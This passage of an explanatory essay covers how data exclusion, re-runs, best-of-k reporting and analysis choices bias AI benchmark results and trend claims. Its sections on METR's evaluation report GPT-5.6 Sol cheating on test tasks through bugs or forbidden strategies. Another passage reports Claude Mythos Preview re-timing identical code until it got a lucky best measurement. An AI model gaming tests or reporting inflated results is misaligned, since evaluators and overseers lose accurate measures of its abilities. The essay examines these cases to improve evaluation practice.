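Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which a model drops a place only when another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Changing the group in first place took dropping 29 human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with two under the ordinary ranking, and 160 on Webdev Arena, compared with 18. On Search Arena it took fewer votes, 25 compared with 61, probably because a rival only had to join the leading group rather than overtake the top model.

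Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students. That is plausible, but MT-bench also has only six models. If every pair of models were compared equally often, 60% of its votes would involve at least one of the top two. With 45 models, the fewest Chatbot Arena could have had, the figure would be 9%. This accounts for a factor of about seven in the percentages, and the near-tie on Chatbot Arena accounts for much more, so it is unclear how much the expert judges contributed.

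### When the approximation misses the worst set

Repeating the analysis without the selected observations can confirm that dropping them reverses the result. Failing to find a reversal is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the approximation used to select observations can miss the ones that matter most.

A derivative measures the effect of slightly reducing an observation's weight, whereas deletion removes all of it. For a straight trend line, the derivative estimate equals the exact effect multiplied by $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage. In the eight-model example, the newest model has a leverage of 0.42, so the approximation puts its effect on the slope at 0.049 instead of 0.083. The method is least accurate for points at the ends of a record, including the newest.

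*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which 1,000 points are scattered around a line with a slope of −1 and one more point lies a million units away along both axes. That point changed the fitted slope to nearly +1. It also pulled the line so close to itself that its residual was almost zero, so the approximation for finding the most influential point to drop chose a different one.

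Outliers can also hide each other's influence, as the last two models did in the earlier trend example, an effect statisticians call masking. In another test, ten distant points changed a slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Neither the approximation nor the sum of the exact effects of single deletions identified the group.

Greedy deletion, in which the analyst removes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats, solved both cases. It was the only method that passed every test, but it can also fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points where the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three. Greedy deletion removes that point first and can't put it back, so it can't find that set.

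They also found a fast way to identify the worst set of a given size for a regression slope. Let $x_i$ be the variable of interest after removing the effects of the other variables, and $r_i$ the residual. Deleting a set $S$ lowers the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}$$

The algorithm starts with a guess, $\eta$, for the largest possible value of this ratio. It scores each point as $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$ and selects the $k$ points with the highest scores. The ratio for those points becomes the new $\eta$, and the process repeats until the selection stops changing. The answer is exact if the adjustment for the other variables stays fixed when points are deleted.

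Other researchers have tried to certify that removing any small set of observations would not reverse a result. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) certified that some conclusions from a Boston housing dataset would hold even if a majority of the observations were removed. Its method works only for regressions with few variables. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) improved the search for sets that reverse a result, but ruling out such sets remained difficult with three or more variables.

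Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) then produced useful guarantees for much larger regressions in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*. The table shows the size of the smallest set of observations that anyone had found to reverse each result when dropped, and the number of deletions that Rubinstein and Hopkins proved necessary to reverse it. Their samples differ slightly from those of Broderick and colleagues.

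| Regression | Observations | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, neighbours, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, neighbours, second period | 3,769 | 21 | 17 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, third period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid, self-rated health | 23,361 | 257 | 77 |
| Accuracy of growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |

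The answer is exactly 5 in the first row and somewhere between 29 and 110 in the last. According to *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, a theoretical paper from 2025, tight bounds require $p + k\sqrt p$ to be much smaller than the sample size, where $p$ is the number of variables and $k$ the number of deletions. The growth regression has 209 variables, so its wide range is unsurprising.

### What a worst case can prove

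Nobody cleaning the data would happen to delete exactly the 19 votes whose removal would most reduce A's lead, so a fragile result is not evidence that anyone has distorted it.

The worst case limits what any exclusion of the same size could do. In the voting example, deleting 80 or fewer votes cannot put B ahead. If the site later removes 50 votes as spam, A will still lead, whichever votes they are. This guarantee requires the exact number of deletions needed to reverse the result, or a proven minimum, because the approximation might have missed a smaller set.

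Real exclusions usually fall between random and worst-case. Suppose a site's spam filter is biased, so that 70% of the votes it deletes are wins for A. Each deletion cuts A's lead by 0.4 votes on average, so erasing the lead takes about 200 deletions instead of the worst-case 80.

The limit applies only to deletions from the data the analyst has, not to votes that someone removed earlier, so the test should start from the data before any exclusions. A re-run can also shift the result more than a deletion, because it can replace an outcome with its opposite. Changing 41 of A's wins into losses would put B ahead, whereas it would take 81 deletions to do the same.

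For some kinds of data, it can also be normal for a result to depend on a few observations. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) developed a test for whether the most influential set, the observations whose removal changes the result most, has more influence than chance would explain. The analyst removes that set, divides the remaining data into blocks, and uses the largest influence in each block to estimate how large the maximum would usually be. In one application, they tested a claim that rugged terrain helped economic development in Africa, a result that may depend on two small island nations.

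This test checks whether an influence is unusual for the data, but even a normal influence can be large enough to reverse the conclusion, which is what the worst-case search checks for. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding fragile results, but they would be less confident that such results apply to a slightly different population. For a leaderboard, that population could be next month's users.

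### Searching only the recent data

To find out how far a result depends on recent data, an analyst can forbid the deletion of anything older than a cutoff date $c$:

$$w_n = 1 \ \text{ if } t_n < c, \qquad w_n \in \{0,1\} \ \text{ if } t_n \ge c$$

The analyst calculates the influences from the full dataset as before, but ranks and deletes only the recent observations. The method needs no other change, though none of the studies above restricted its search this way. The analyst should set the cutoff for what counts as recent before anyone sees the influences, or the data could affect that choice too.

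Suppose A won 58 of the last 100 votes in the original example. Even if the analyst deleted all 58 wins, A would still lead by 482 to 460, so no exclusion confined to those 100 votes could remove A's lead. Deleting 19 of the 58 would make the lead non-significant, but so would deleting 19 of A's wins from almost any earlier block of 100. Repeating the search on an older block of the same size can show whether the recent data matter more than the rest.

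A newly released model on a leaderboard has only recent votes, so a search restricted to dropping recent votes could delete its entire record. Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem in tennis and included only players with at least 20 matches. A leaderboard analyst could likewise require every model to keep a minimum number of votes.

Trend lines usually have so few points that no approximation is necessary. If only the last three of the eight models in the earlier example can be dropped, there are seven possible exclusions, and the analyst can refit the line for each. The forecast from all eight models was 11.75 doublings by quarter 11. The four exclusions that remove the newest model lower the forecast to 11. The other three raise it to between 11.9 and 12.3, even though they remove only models that were exactly on the trend, because the newest model then has more leverage.

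## Re-running evaluations, changing tasks and discarding runs

Re-running an evaluation produces new scores, whereas deleting observations only changes which existing scores are used. After a re-run, someone has to decide whether to replace the old score with the new one, keep both or leave the new one unreported.

### Why a second run gives a different score

An AI model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much when it kept the set-up the same. Evaluators therefore usually run the benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the results.

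Scores on tests of agents also depend on the agent software. Switching it changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. In an Anthropic test of speeding up low-level code, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard agent software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours, so the model fell short of the eight-hour mark with the standard software but passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental version.

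Some benchmarks use a second AI model to grade answers or play a user, and the choice of that model can noticeably change the score. The way evaluators connect to the model being tested can also change the score. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. With Claude Fable 5, the connection could even determine which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic screened prompts for certain sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Evaluators who connected directly got a refusal unless they had turned on a similar fallback.

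Averaging many runs reduces the random variation in results, but it doesn't correct for a difference in set-up that affects every run. A hundred runs with the wrong agent software would give a precise estimate of the model's score with that software, which may differ from its score with the right software.

### Keeping the best run

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and on each run the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. If the answers are independent, the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

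$$s=\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to $s$. If a model always solves 55 of the questions, never solves 15, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 30, its average score is 70 and $s$ is $\sqrt{30\times 0.25}$, or 2.7 points.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of $k$ runs is on average $c_k s$ above the true mean, where

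$$c_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a run falls below $x$. The power $k-1$ appears because the other $k-1$ runs must all fall below the best one. The table gives the results for the 100-question test.

| Runs | Expected excess of the best run | In points | Standard deviation of the average of all runs, in points |
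|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.56 s | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 s | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 s | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 s | 6.2 | 0.4 |

Running an evaluation more times makes the average score more accurate but the best score more misleading. If a developer reports the best of ten runs for its own model and a single run for an equally good rival, its own model will score higher about 91% of the time, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest and ten of them are of the developer's model.

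Re-running a test only after a low score biases the result upward, even if the evaluator never picks the best score. Suppose the evaluator runs the test once, reports the score if it is above the expected 70, and otherwise runs the test again and reports the second score, whatever it is. The reported score is too high by $0.40s$ on average, or 1.1 points, because high first scores are kept and low ones are replaced. Averaging the two scores whenever there is a second run only halves the bias.

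The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale to Claude Mythos Preview's repeated timing of its own code, described earlier. In its notes, the model described the exercise as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". The best of 160 identical runs should be about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the best of 80 about 2.4. A "new best" only about two standard deviations from the median therefore gave no reason to think that the code had improved, and the median was the right figure to report.

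Evaluators sometimes want the best score from several attempts. Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview include the best speed-up on the coding task and the highest score on a task in which the model trains a four-legged robot. A user who can try ten solutions benefits from the fastest one, provided that a new measurement confirms its speed. But best scores are comparable between models only if every model gets the same number of attempts.

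### METR's new tasks and software

In January 2026 METR re-measured time horizons after changing both its tasks and its testing software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or modified generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

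GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR's error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, so changes of this size are not shocking. GPT-5's new figure is inside its old 95% interval, and GPT-4's is just below the 4.0-minute lower bound of its own. But those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones, so relative to the task changes it made, the shifts are larger than they look.

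When an evaluator changes two things at once, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much each change affected the result. METR therefore tested three models on both task sets with both kinds of software. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
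| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks account for the whole increase, since the new software alone lowered the horizon. For GPT-4o, either change alone cut the horizon by about a third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed. Luck in the runs affects every cell, but METR found that on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often with the old software than with the new. Overall, METR attributed most of the differences in horizon to the change in tasks and to random noise.

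METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly from the original ones in their distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. The new tasks were not in the original study but later passed quality checks. Adding them was a reasonable way to enlarge the test, and the longer tasks lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. But the change also means that horizons from before and after January 2026 measure slightly different things, even though they have the same name and unit.

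### The models that nobody could test again

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that were far from the frontier at release, because they were unlikely to affect the trend. An early GPT-4 and o1-preview are in the new record only because METR had run them on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them.

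Missing models matter most for the oldest measurements. If the original measurement of GPT-3 was wrong, METR could correct it only by rebuilding the set-up around an obsolete model, whereas it can check a doubtful result for a current model by running it again. The newest points can therefore become more accurate while the oldest keep their original errors, and fitting one trend line to both treats them as the same kind of data.

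If METR used the old horizons to decide which models were too far from the frontier to re-test, it would have been more likely to re-test models whose first results were high by luck. On average, the horizons of the re-tested models should then fall towards their true levels. Horizons instead rose for five of the seven models for which METR listed a change, so this selection can't explain the increases. It could have contributed a little to the falls for the two GPT-4 versions.

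### A corrected fit and the public tasks

METR's correction in March 2026 changed published horizons without a single new run. METR's curve-fitting software was meant to choose the curve that made the observed successes and failures most probable. METR explained in a note that it had instead been maximising

$$C\,\ell - \beta^2$$

where $\ell$ measures how well the curve fits the results and $\beta$ is its slope. The setting $C$ was only 10, so the second term pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

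The mistake made the fitted curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results mainly determine the left side of its curve, and a shallower curve from there falls to 50% at a longer task length. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at too short a length. Correcting the error cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. It also made recent progress look slower, even though the data had not changed.

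METR made the correction on 3 March, according to its change log, eleven days after it published its first figure for Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest horizon of any model. People are more likely to find errors when a surprising result makes them look. What prompted the search hardly matters here, because the penalty was wrong for every model and METR removed it for all of them.

The same note also reports results without the public tasks. About 15% of the task set is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. Leaving these tasks out is a sensible rule because developers might train on them, and it can be applied without looking at the scores. For most models, it changed the horizon by only 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, as mentioned earlier.

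Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 hadn't fully mastered, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same tasks. This looks like the result of training on the tasks, but METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, which is consistent with Anthropic's denial. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising code or a model, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on other optimisation problems.

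The private-only horizon is too low if the scores are genuine, because the exclusion removes a kind of work the model excels at, and the full figure is too high if they aren't. Testing the model on new private tasks of the same type would show which explanation is right, but rerunning the existing tasks would not. METR suspects that the result only shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon, which seems the most likely explanation. The exclusion is legitimate either way, but applying it only to Opus 4.6 because 12 hours looked too long would be selective.

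### Runs in which the model cheated

METR defines cheating as raising a score through a bug or a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended, and its standard procedure counts a run with cheating as a failure. METR (2026) reported that this choice mattered more than anything else in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software.

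| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have gone like the honest runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | It would have succeeded |

The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year of progress even at METR's fastest published rate. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

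A model's measured success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts runs in which it cheated. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three runs in which it cheated. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if the evaluator drops them and 83% if they count as successes. If the model had made those three attempts honestly, its success rate would have been between 33% and 83%. If it cheated on all six, the range is 0% to 100%, and dropping the runs leaves no data from which to calculate a rate.

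Dropping runs in which the model cheated gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats as often when it could have succeeded honestly as when it couldn't. A model may well be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. The remaining runs would then make it look too capable, and the hardest tasks would lose the most data. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way. It had few long tasks to begin with, since only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

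Two advantages of METR's standard rule are that METR adopted it before testing this model and that it gives no credit for cheating. Its weakness is that a model which often cheats gets a low horizon even if it could have done the work without cheating, so the rule penalises some models more than others. If newer models cheat more, the rule will also make progress look slower than it is. Cheating that the reviewers miss counts as success, which raises the horizon instead.

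For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead excluded the affected trials. Anthropic and METR may therefore have scored the same behaviour differently, which can affect comparisons between their results. The difference is negligible when cheating is rare and honest attempts are plentiful, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the two treatments gave results of 11 hours and 71 hours.

Repairing the task and running it again avoids the problem. METR believes that both the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating. But the test would have changed, so older models would need to be re-run on it too.

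### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's ranking can favour a developer that enters many versions of a model and releases only the best, even if all the users' votes are genuine. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for unreleased models on the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

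To measure the benefit, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena wrote that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also pointed out, correctly, that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped. Each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly one time in four. But a developer can exploit these chance differences by publishing only the better score. Doing so would have moved Cohere up four places without any improvement in its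 model.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but summarized the results in two incompatible ways, as a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and as a gain of about 50 from testing 20. By the best-of-$k$ formula, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points for the first and 27 for the second. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own simulation, with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, gave a gain of around 11 points.

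A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck alone, which comes out well below 100 points. With $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents, a score on the Arena's scale has a standard deviation of about $347/\sqrt n$ points. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. The Cohere copies had wider intervals, and at that precision the best of 27 would gain about 22 points.

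Variants are not usually identical, though. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical critique of the simulation, separates choosing a variant that really is better from choosing one that was lucky. It regards the first as part of a benchmark's job. If the variants' true scores have standard deviation $\tau$ and the voting noise has standard deviation $s$, then the best of $k$ gains

$$c_k\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$$

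and on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of the gain is real. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 points and $s$ is 8, which corresponds to about 2,000 votes. The best of 27 variants then scores about 26 points above the average one, of which 16 points are real and 10 are luck.

As LMArena says, new votes dilute the luck, but only gradually. If the site adds 2,000 fresh votes to the 2,000 from the private test, the excess falls from 10 points to 5. A score based only on the fresh votes would have no excess. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The label warns readers while the excess is largest, but by this calculation half the excess would remain when the label is removed.

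Fresh votes do not remove the 16 real points, which are harder to judge. Arena users really do prefer the chosen variant, but a rival that entered only one version had no variants to choose from. Singh and colleagues also worry that repeated testing fits models to the tastes of Arena users without making them better in general.

LMArena defended itself on Twitter by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this ignores the main problem, which is that a developer can use the private scores to decide what to release. The unpublished scores would also show how many attempts a developer needed to produce a good model. LMArena's leaderboard policy of September 2025 still limits the leaderboard to generally available models, though the company now publishes a log of changes to its ranking method.

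### When a re-run is proper

A re-run needs a reason that would also have applied if the score had been high. Anthropic's text-length bug was such a reason, but it is less clear whether ordinary debugging is. Epoch AI describes evaluators of open models trying one hosting company after another to reproduce known scores. An evaluator who stops looking for faults as soon as the score matches the developer's will find bugs that lower scores but miss those that raise them. Evaluators can avoid this by checking the logs of every run for errors, whatever the score.

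The same rule should also apply to every model. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, which is better than dropping them. Long runs have more time to break down, so dropping broken runs would remove more runs from the hardest tasks than from easier ones. But the rule must define what counts as a breakdown. If a model exhausts the computer's memory, one evaluator might restart the run and another might count it as a failure, and the difference between their scores would partly reflect that decision.

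Epoch AI has used two rules for handling errors. When it compared hosting companies, it retried a question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer, because a customer of that host would also have got no answer. For its public benchmark results, it wants to measure the model itself, so it retries until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. Either rule is fair if it applies to every model in a comparison, but it would be unfair to use the second, more lenient rule for a favoured model and the first for its rivals.

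Finally, the evaluator should report the old result alongside the new one. In January 2026 METR listed its old and new horizons side by side, which shows that GPT-4's fell by more than half. Anthropic's table for Mythos Preview gives only the updated scores for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell how much the bug had changed them. If a fault spoiled the first run, the new score should count and the old one is there for information. If nothing was wrong with the first run, the second is another sample, and the evaluator should average the two. Even then, the average is unbiased only if the evaluator would also have done a second run after a high first score.

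## How choices made after seeing the data bias results

Re-running only the evaluations with low scores biases the result. Running a single analysis can bias it in the same way if the researchers would have chosen a different analysis had the data been different.

### One test, many possible tests

Suppose an analyst has the scores of two equally good AI models in five subjects. The analyst plots the scores, notices that the largest gap is in chemistry, thinks of a sensible reason for it and runs one significance test, on chemistry. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive (a significant result where there is no real difference) 5% of the time. If the five subjects are independent and equally noisy, this procedure gives one 23% of the time, because the analyst always tests the subject with the largest gap, and that test is significant whenever any of the five would have been.

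If a colleague had chosen chemistry before seeing any scores, the same test would have given the same p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least that large between equally good models. But the p-value would be valid only for the colleague, because the analyst chose chemistry after seeing the scores.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that many published false positives arise like this. They write $T$ for a test, $y$ for the data and $\varphi$ for all the choices that go into the test, including which observations to leave out. They then distinguish four procedures:

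- $T(y)$: only one test is possible.
- $T(y;\varphi)$: several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- $T(y;\varphi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but the data influence which one.
- $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is often called fishing.

Running only one test doesn't mean that researchers fixed their choices before seeing the data. But when someone criticizes their choices as data-dependent, researchers tend to hear an accusation of fishing, which means trying many tests and reporting the ones that worked. They reply, truthfully, that they ran only one.

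One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study by the psychologists Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy meant to include only women more than five days from the start of a period, but they included 9 women who did not qualify in one sample of 24. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 only. If the days that study left out had obscured the pattern, Beall and Tracy could have switched to its rule and sincerely said they were following the literature.

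A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. That frequency depends on what the researchers would have counted as a result if the data had come out differently, so it is fair to criticise them for what they might have done with data they never saw.

A researcher's claim that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data showed may be true, but nobody can check it without a dated plan. The researcher could instead admit that the analysis would have changed, and argue that scientists should report what they find. Gelman and Loken sympathise with this argument, but point out that the researcher then has to give up the p-value as evidence.

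Looking at the data first can also lead to a correct discovery that no one would have planned to look for. A statistician commenting on Gelman's *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) described trying to classify tumours and finding that the weekday of the biopsy had a strong effect. The laboratory processed most samples the next day but kept Friday's in the freezer until Monday. This schedule made the finding believable, and a p-value would have added little.

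Analysis choices made after seeing the data matter most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. If one model solves 90% of a large benchmark and another solves 30%, no reasonable choice of subset will reverse their ranking.

### The arithmetic of false positives

If nothing is going on, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that $k$ independent tests produce at least one false positive is therefore

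$$1-0.95^k$$

This gives the 40% mentioned earlier for ten tests, 23% for five and just over half for fourteen.

Tests that share data tend to give the same result, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Ten copies of the same test have the same 5% chance of a false positive as one test. Most alternative analyses of one dataset fall between identical and independent.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured the effect of some common choices by simulating 15,000 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each experiment started with two groups of 20 observations. The last column below converts the paper's false-positive rates into the number of independent tests that would produce the same rate.

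| What the researcher may do | False positives at the 5% level | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an interaction with it | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Run three groups and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.6 |
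| The first two combined | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| The first three combined | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| All four combined | 60.7% | 18 |

The three tests in the first row overlap, so together they bias results about as much as two separate tests would. But when a researcher combines choices, the number of possible analyses multiplies, so four modest choices bias results as much as 18 separate tests.

The simulated researcher tries every option and reports any success, so these rates reflect an exhaustive search. Someone who glances at the data and runs one promising test will usually bias the results less, though in the five-subject example a glance was enough to cause the full bias. The simulations also left out some common choices, such as excluding observations. In about 30 psychology articles on reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers had discarded responses as too slow using cutoffs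 that ranged from 1 to 5 seconds, or cutoffs based on percentages or standard deviations. Any of these rules might be reasonable, so a researcher could defend whichever one happened to work.

To show what choices made after seeing the data can produce, "False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment in which students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard another song. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

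The second row of the table is an example of optional stopping, in which a researcher decides whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. This makes false positives more likely, even though more data normally makes a result more accurate, because the researcher stops if chance makes the result significant and otherwise keeps collecting. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after every further observation per group and gives up at 50. This researcher finds a non-existent effect 22% of the time, and would be certain to find one eventually if there were no limit. Testing only after every tenth observation lowers the rate to 14%, and also starting from 20 observations per group lowers it to 11.5%.

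### Forks at the end of a record

Analysts who track a trend face optional stopping, because new data keep arriving and they choose when to publish. They can also call a surprising new data point either an outlier or a turning point without running any extra tests.

The eight-model example shows how much bias this can cause. Suppose progress is perfectly steady, and models again scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. An analyst who expects a speed-up fits a line to the first seven models and then looks at the eighth. If it is above the line, the analyst keeps it as news. If it is below, the analyst suspects a faulty test run and leaves it out. By the earlier calculations, the eighth model's height $d$ above that line has a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings, and keeping the model changes the forecast for quarter 11 by $0.75d$. For a bell curve, the average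 of $d$, with negative values counted as zero, is 0.40 times its standard deviation. The forecast is therefore too high by

$$0.75\times 0.40\times 0.65\approx 0.20\ \text{doublings}$$

on average, or about 15%. Always keeping the newest model would cause no bias, and neither would always dropping it. The bias comes entirely from letting the score decide.

Waiting for more data can also produce false findings. Suppose the analyst announces a speed-up if a new model scores so far above the trend that chance would put it there only 5% of the time, and otherwise waits for the next model. If one model comes out each quarter and the trend never changes, the analyst has a 19% chance of announcing a speed-up within a year. If the analyst would also announce that progress has stalled after a score equally far below the trend, the chance of at least one false announcement within the year rises to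 34%.

The public can get the same result without any individual behaving this way. Many people watch the charts of AI progress, and they are more likely to write about a new point if it looks like a break in the trend. The articles as a group then over-represent surprises, even if each analysis is honest.

### The global warming slowdown after 1998

Climate scientists argued about this problem for years. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperatures, made 1998 exceptionally warm. Trends calculated from around that year showed slow warming, and in about 2009 researchers began publishing papers about a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming.

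Papers reporting a pause in global warming disagreed about when it happened. Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, found 224 papers that mentioned a pause or hiatus in the title or abstract, of which 90 gave the dates and temperature data needed to check the claim. Start years ranged from 1995 to 2004 and durations from about 10 to 20 years, and the papers usually gave little or no statistical justification for the start year. Most early papers used the term to mean that warming had stopped, while later ones often meant only that it had slowed.

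*Change points of global temperature* (Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell, 2015) fitted connected straight lines to four temperature records and estimated from the data how many times the slope had changed and when. The best fit had changes in about 1912, 1940 and 1970, and none after that. Leaving out 2013 and 2014 made no difference. The paper also simulated temperatures with no warming after 1998, to check whether its method could find a pause in so short a period. The method detected the change in 92% of the simulations. This is good evidence against a complete stop in warming, but a slowing would have been harder to detect.

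Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, calculated how much the choice of dates mattered. They simulated 10,000 versions of the years 1972 to 2014, with warming at a constant rate and the usual year-to-year noise. They counted how many versions contained at least one 14-year period with a trend as low as the real one for 2001 to 2014.

| Temperature record | Warming per decade, 1972–2000 | Warming per decade, 2001–2014 | Chance of so low a trend in one randomly chosen period | Chance of at least one such period |
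|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 0.17 °C | 0.03 °C | under 2% | 31% |
| GISTEMP | 0.17 °C | 0.07 °C | under 10% | 73% |

There are thirty 14-year periods in those 43 years. If they were independent and each had a 2% chance of showing such a slow trend, at least one would do so 45% of the time. The simulated figure is lower, partly because neighbouring periods share most of their data, but it is still far too high for the slowdown to count as evidence of a change. For another popular choice of dates, 2000 to 2012, the chance of finding at least one period that slow was 96% in the GISTEMP record. These calculations slightly overstate the evidence for a slowdown, because they treat the 14-year length as given, although researchers also chose it after seeing the data.

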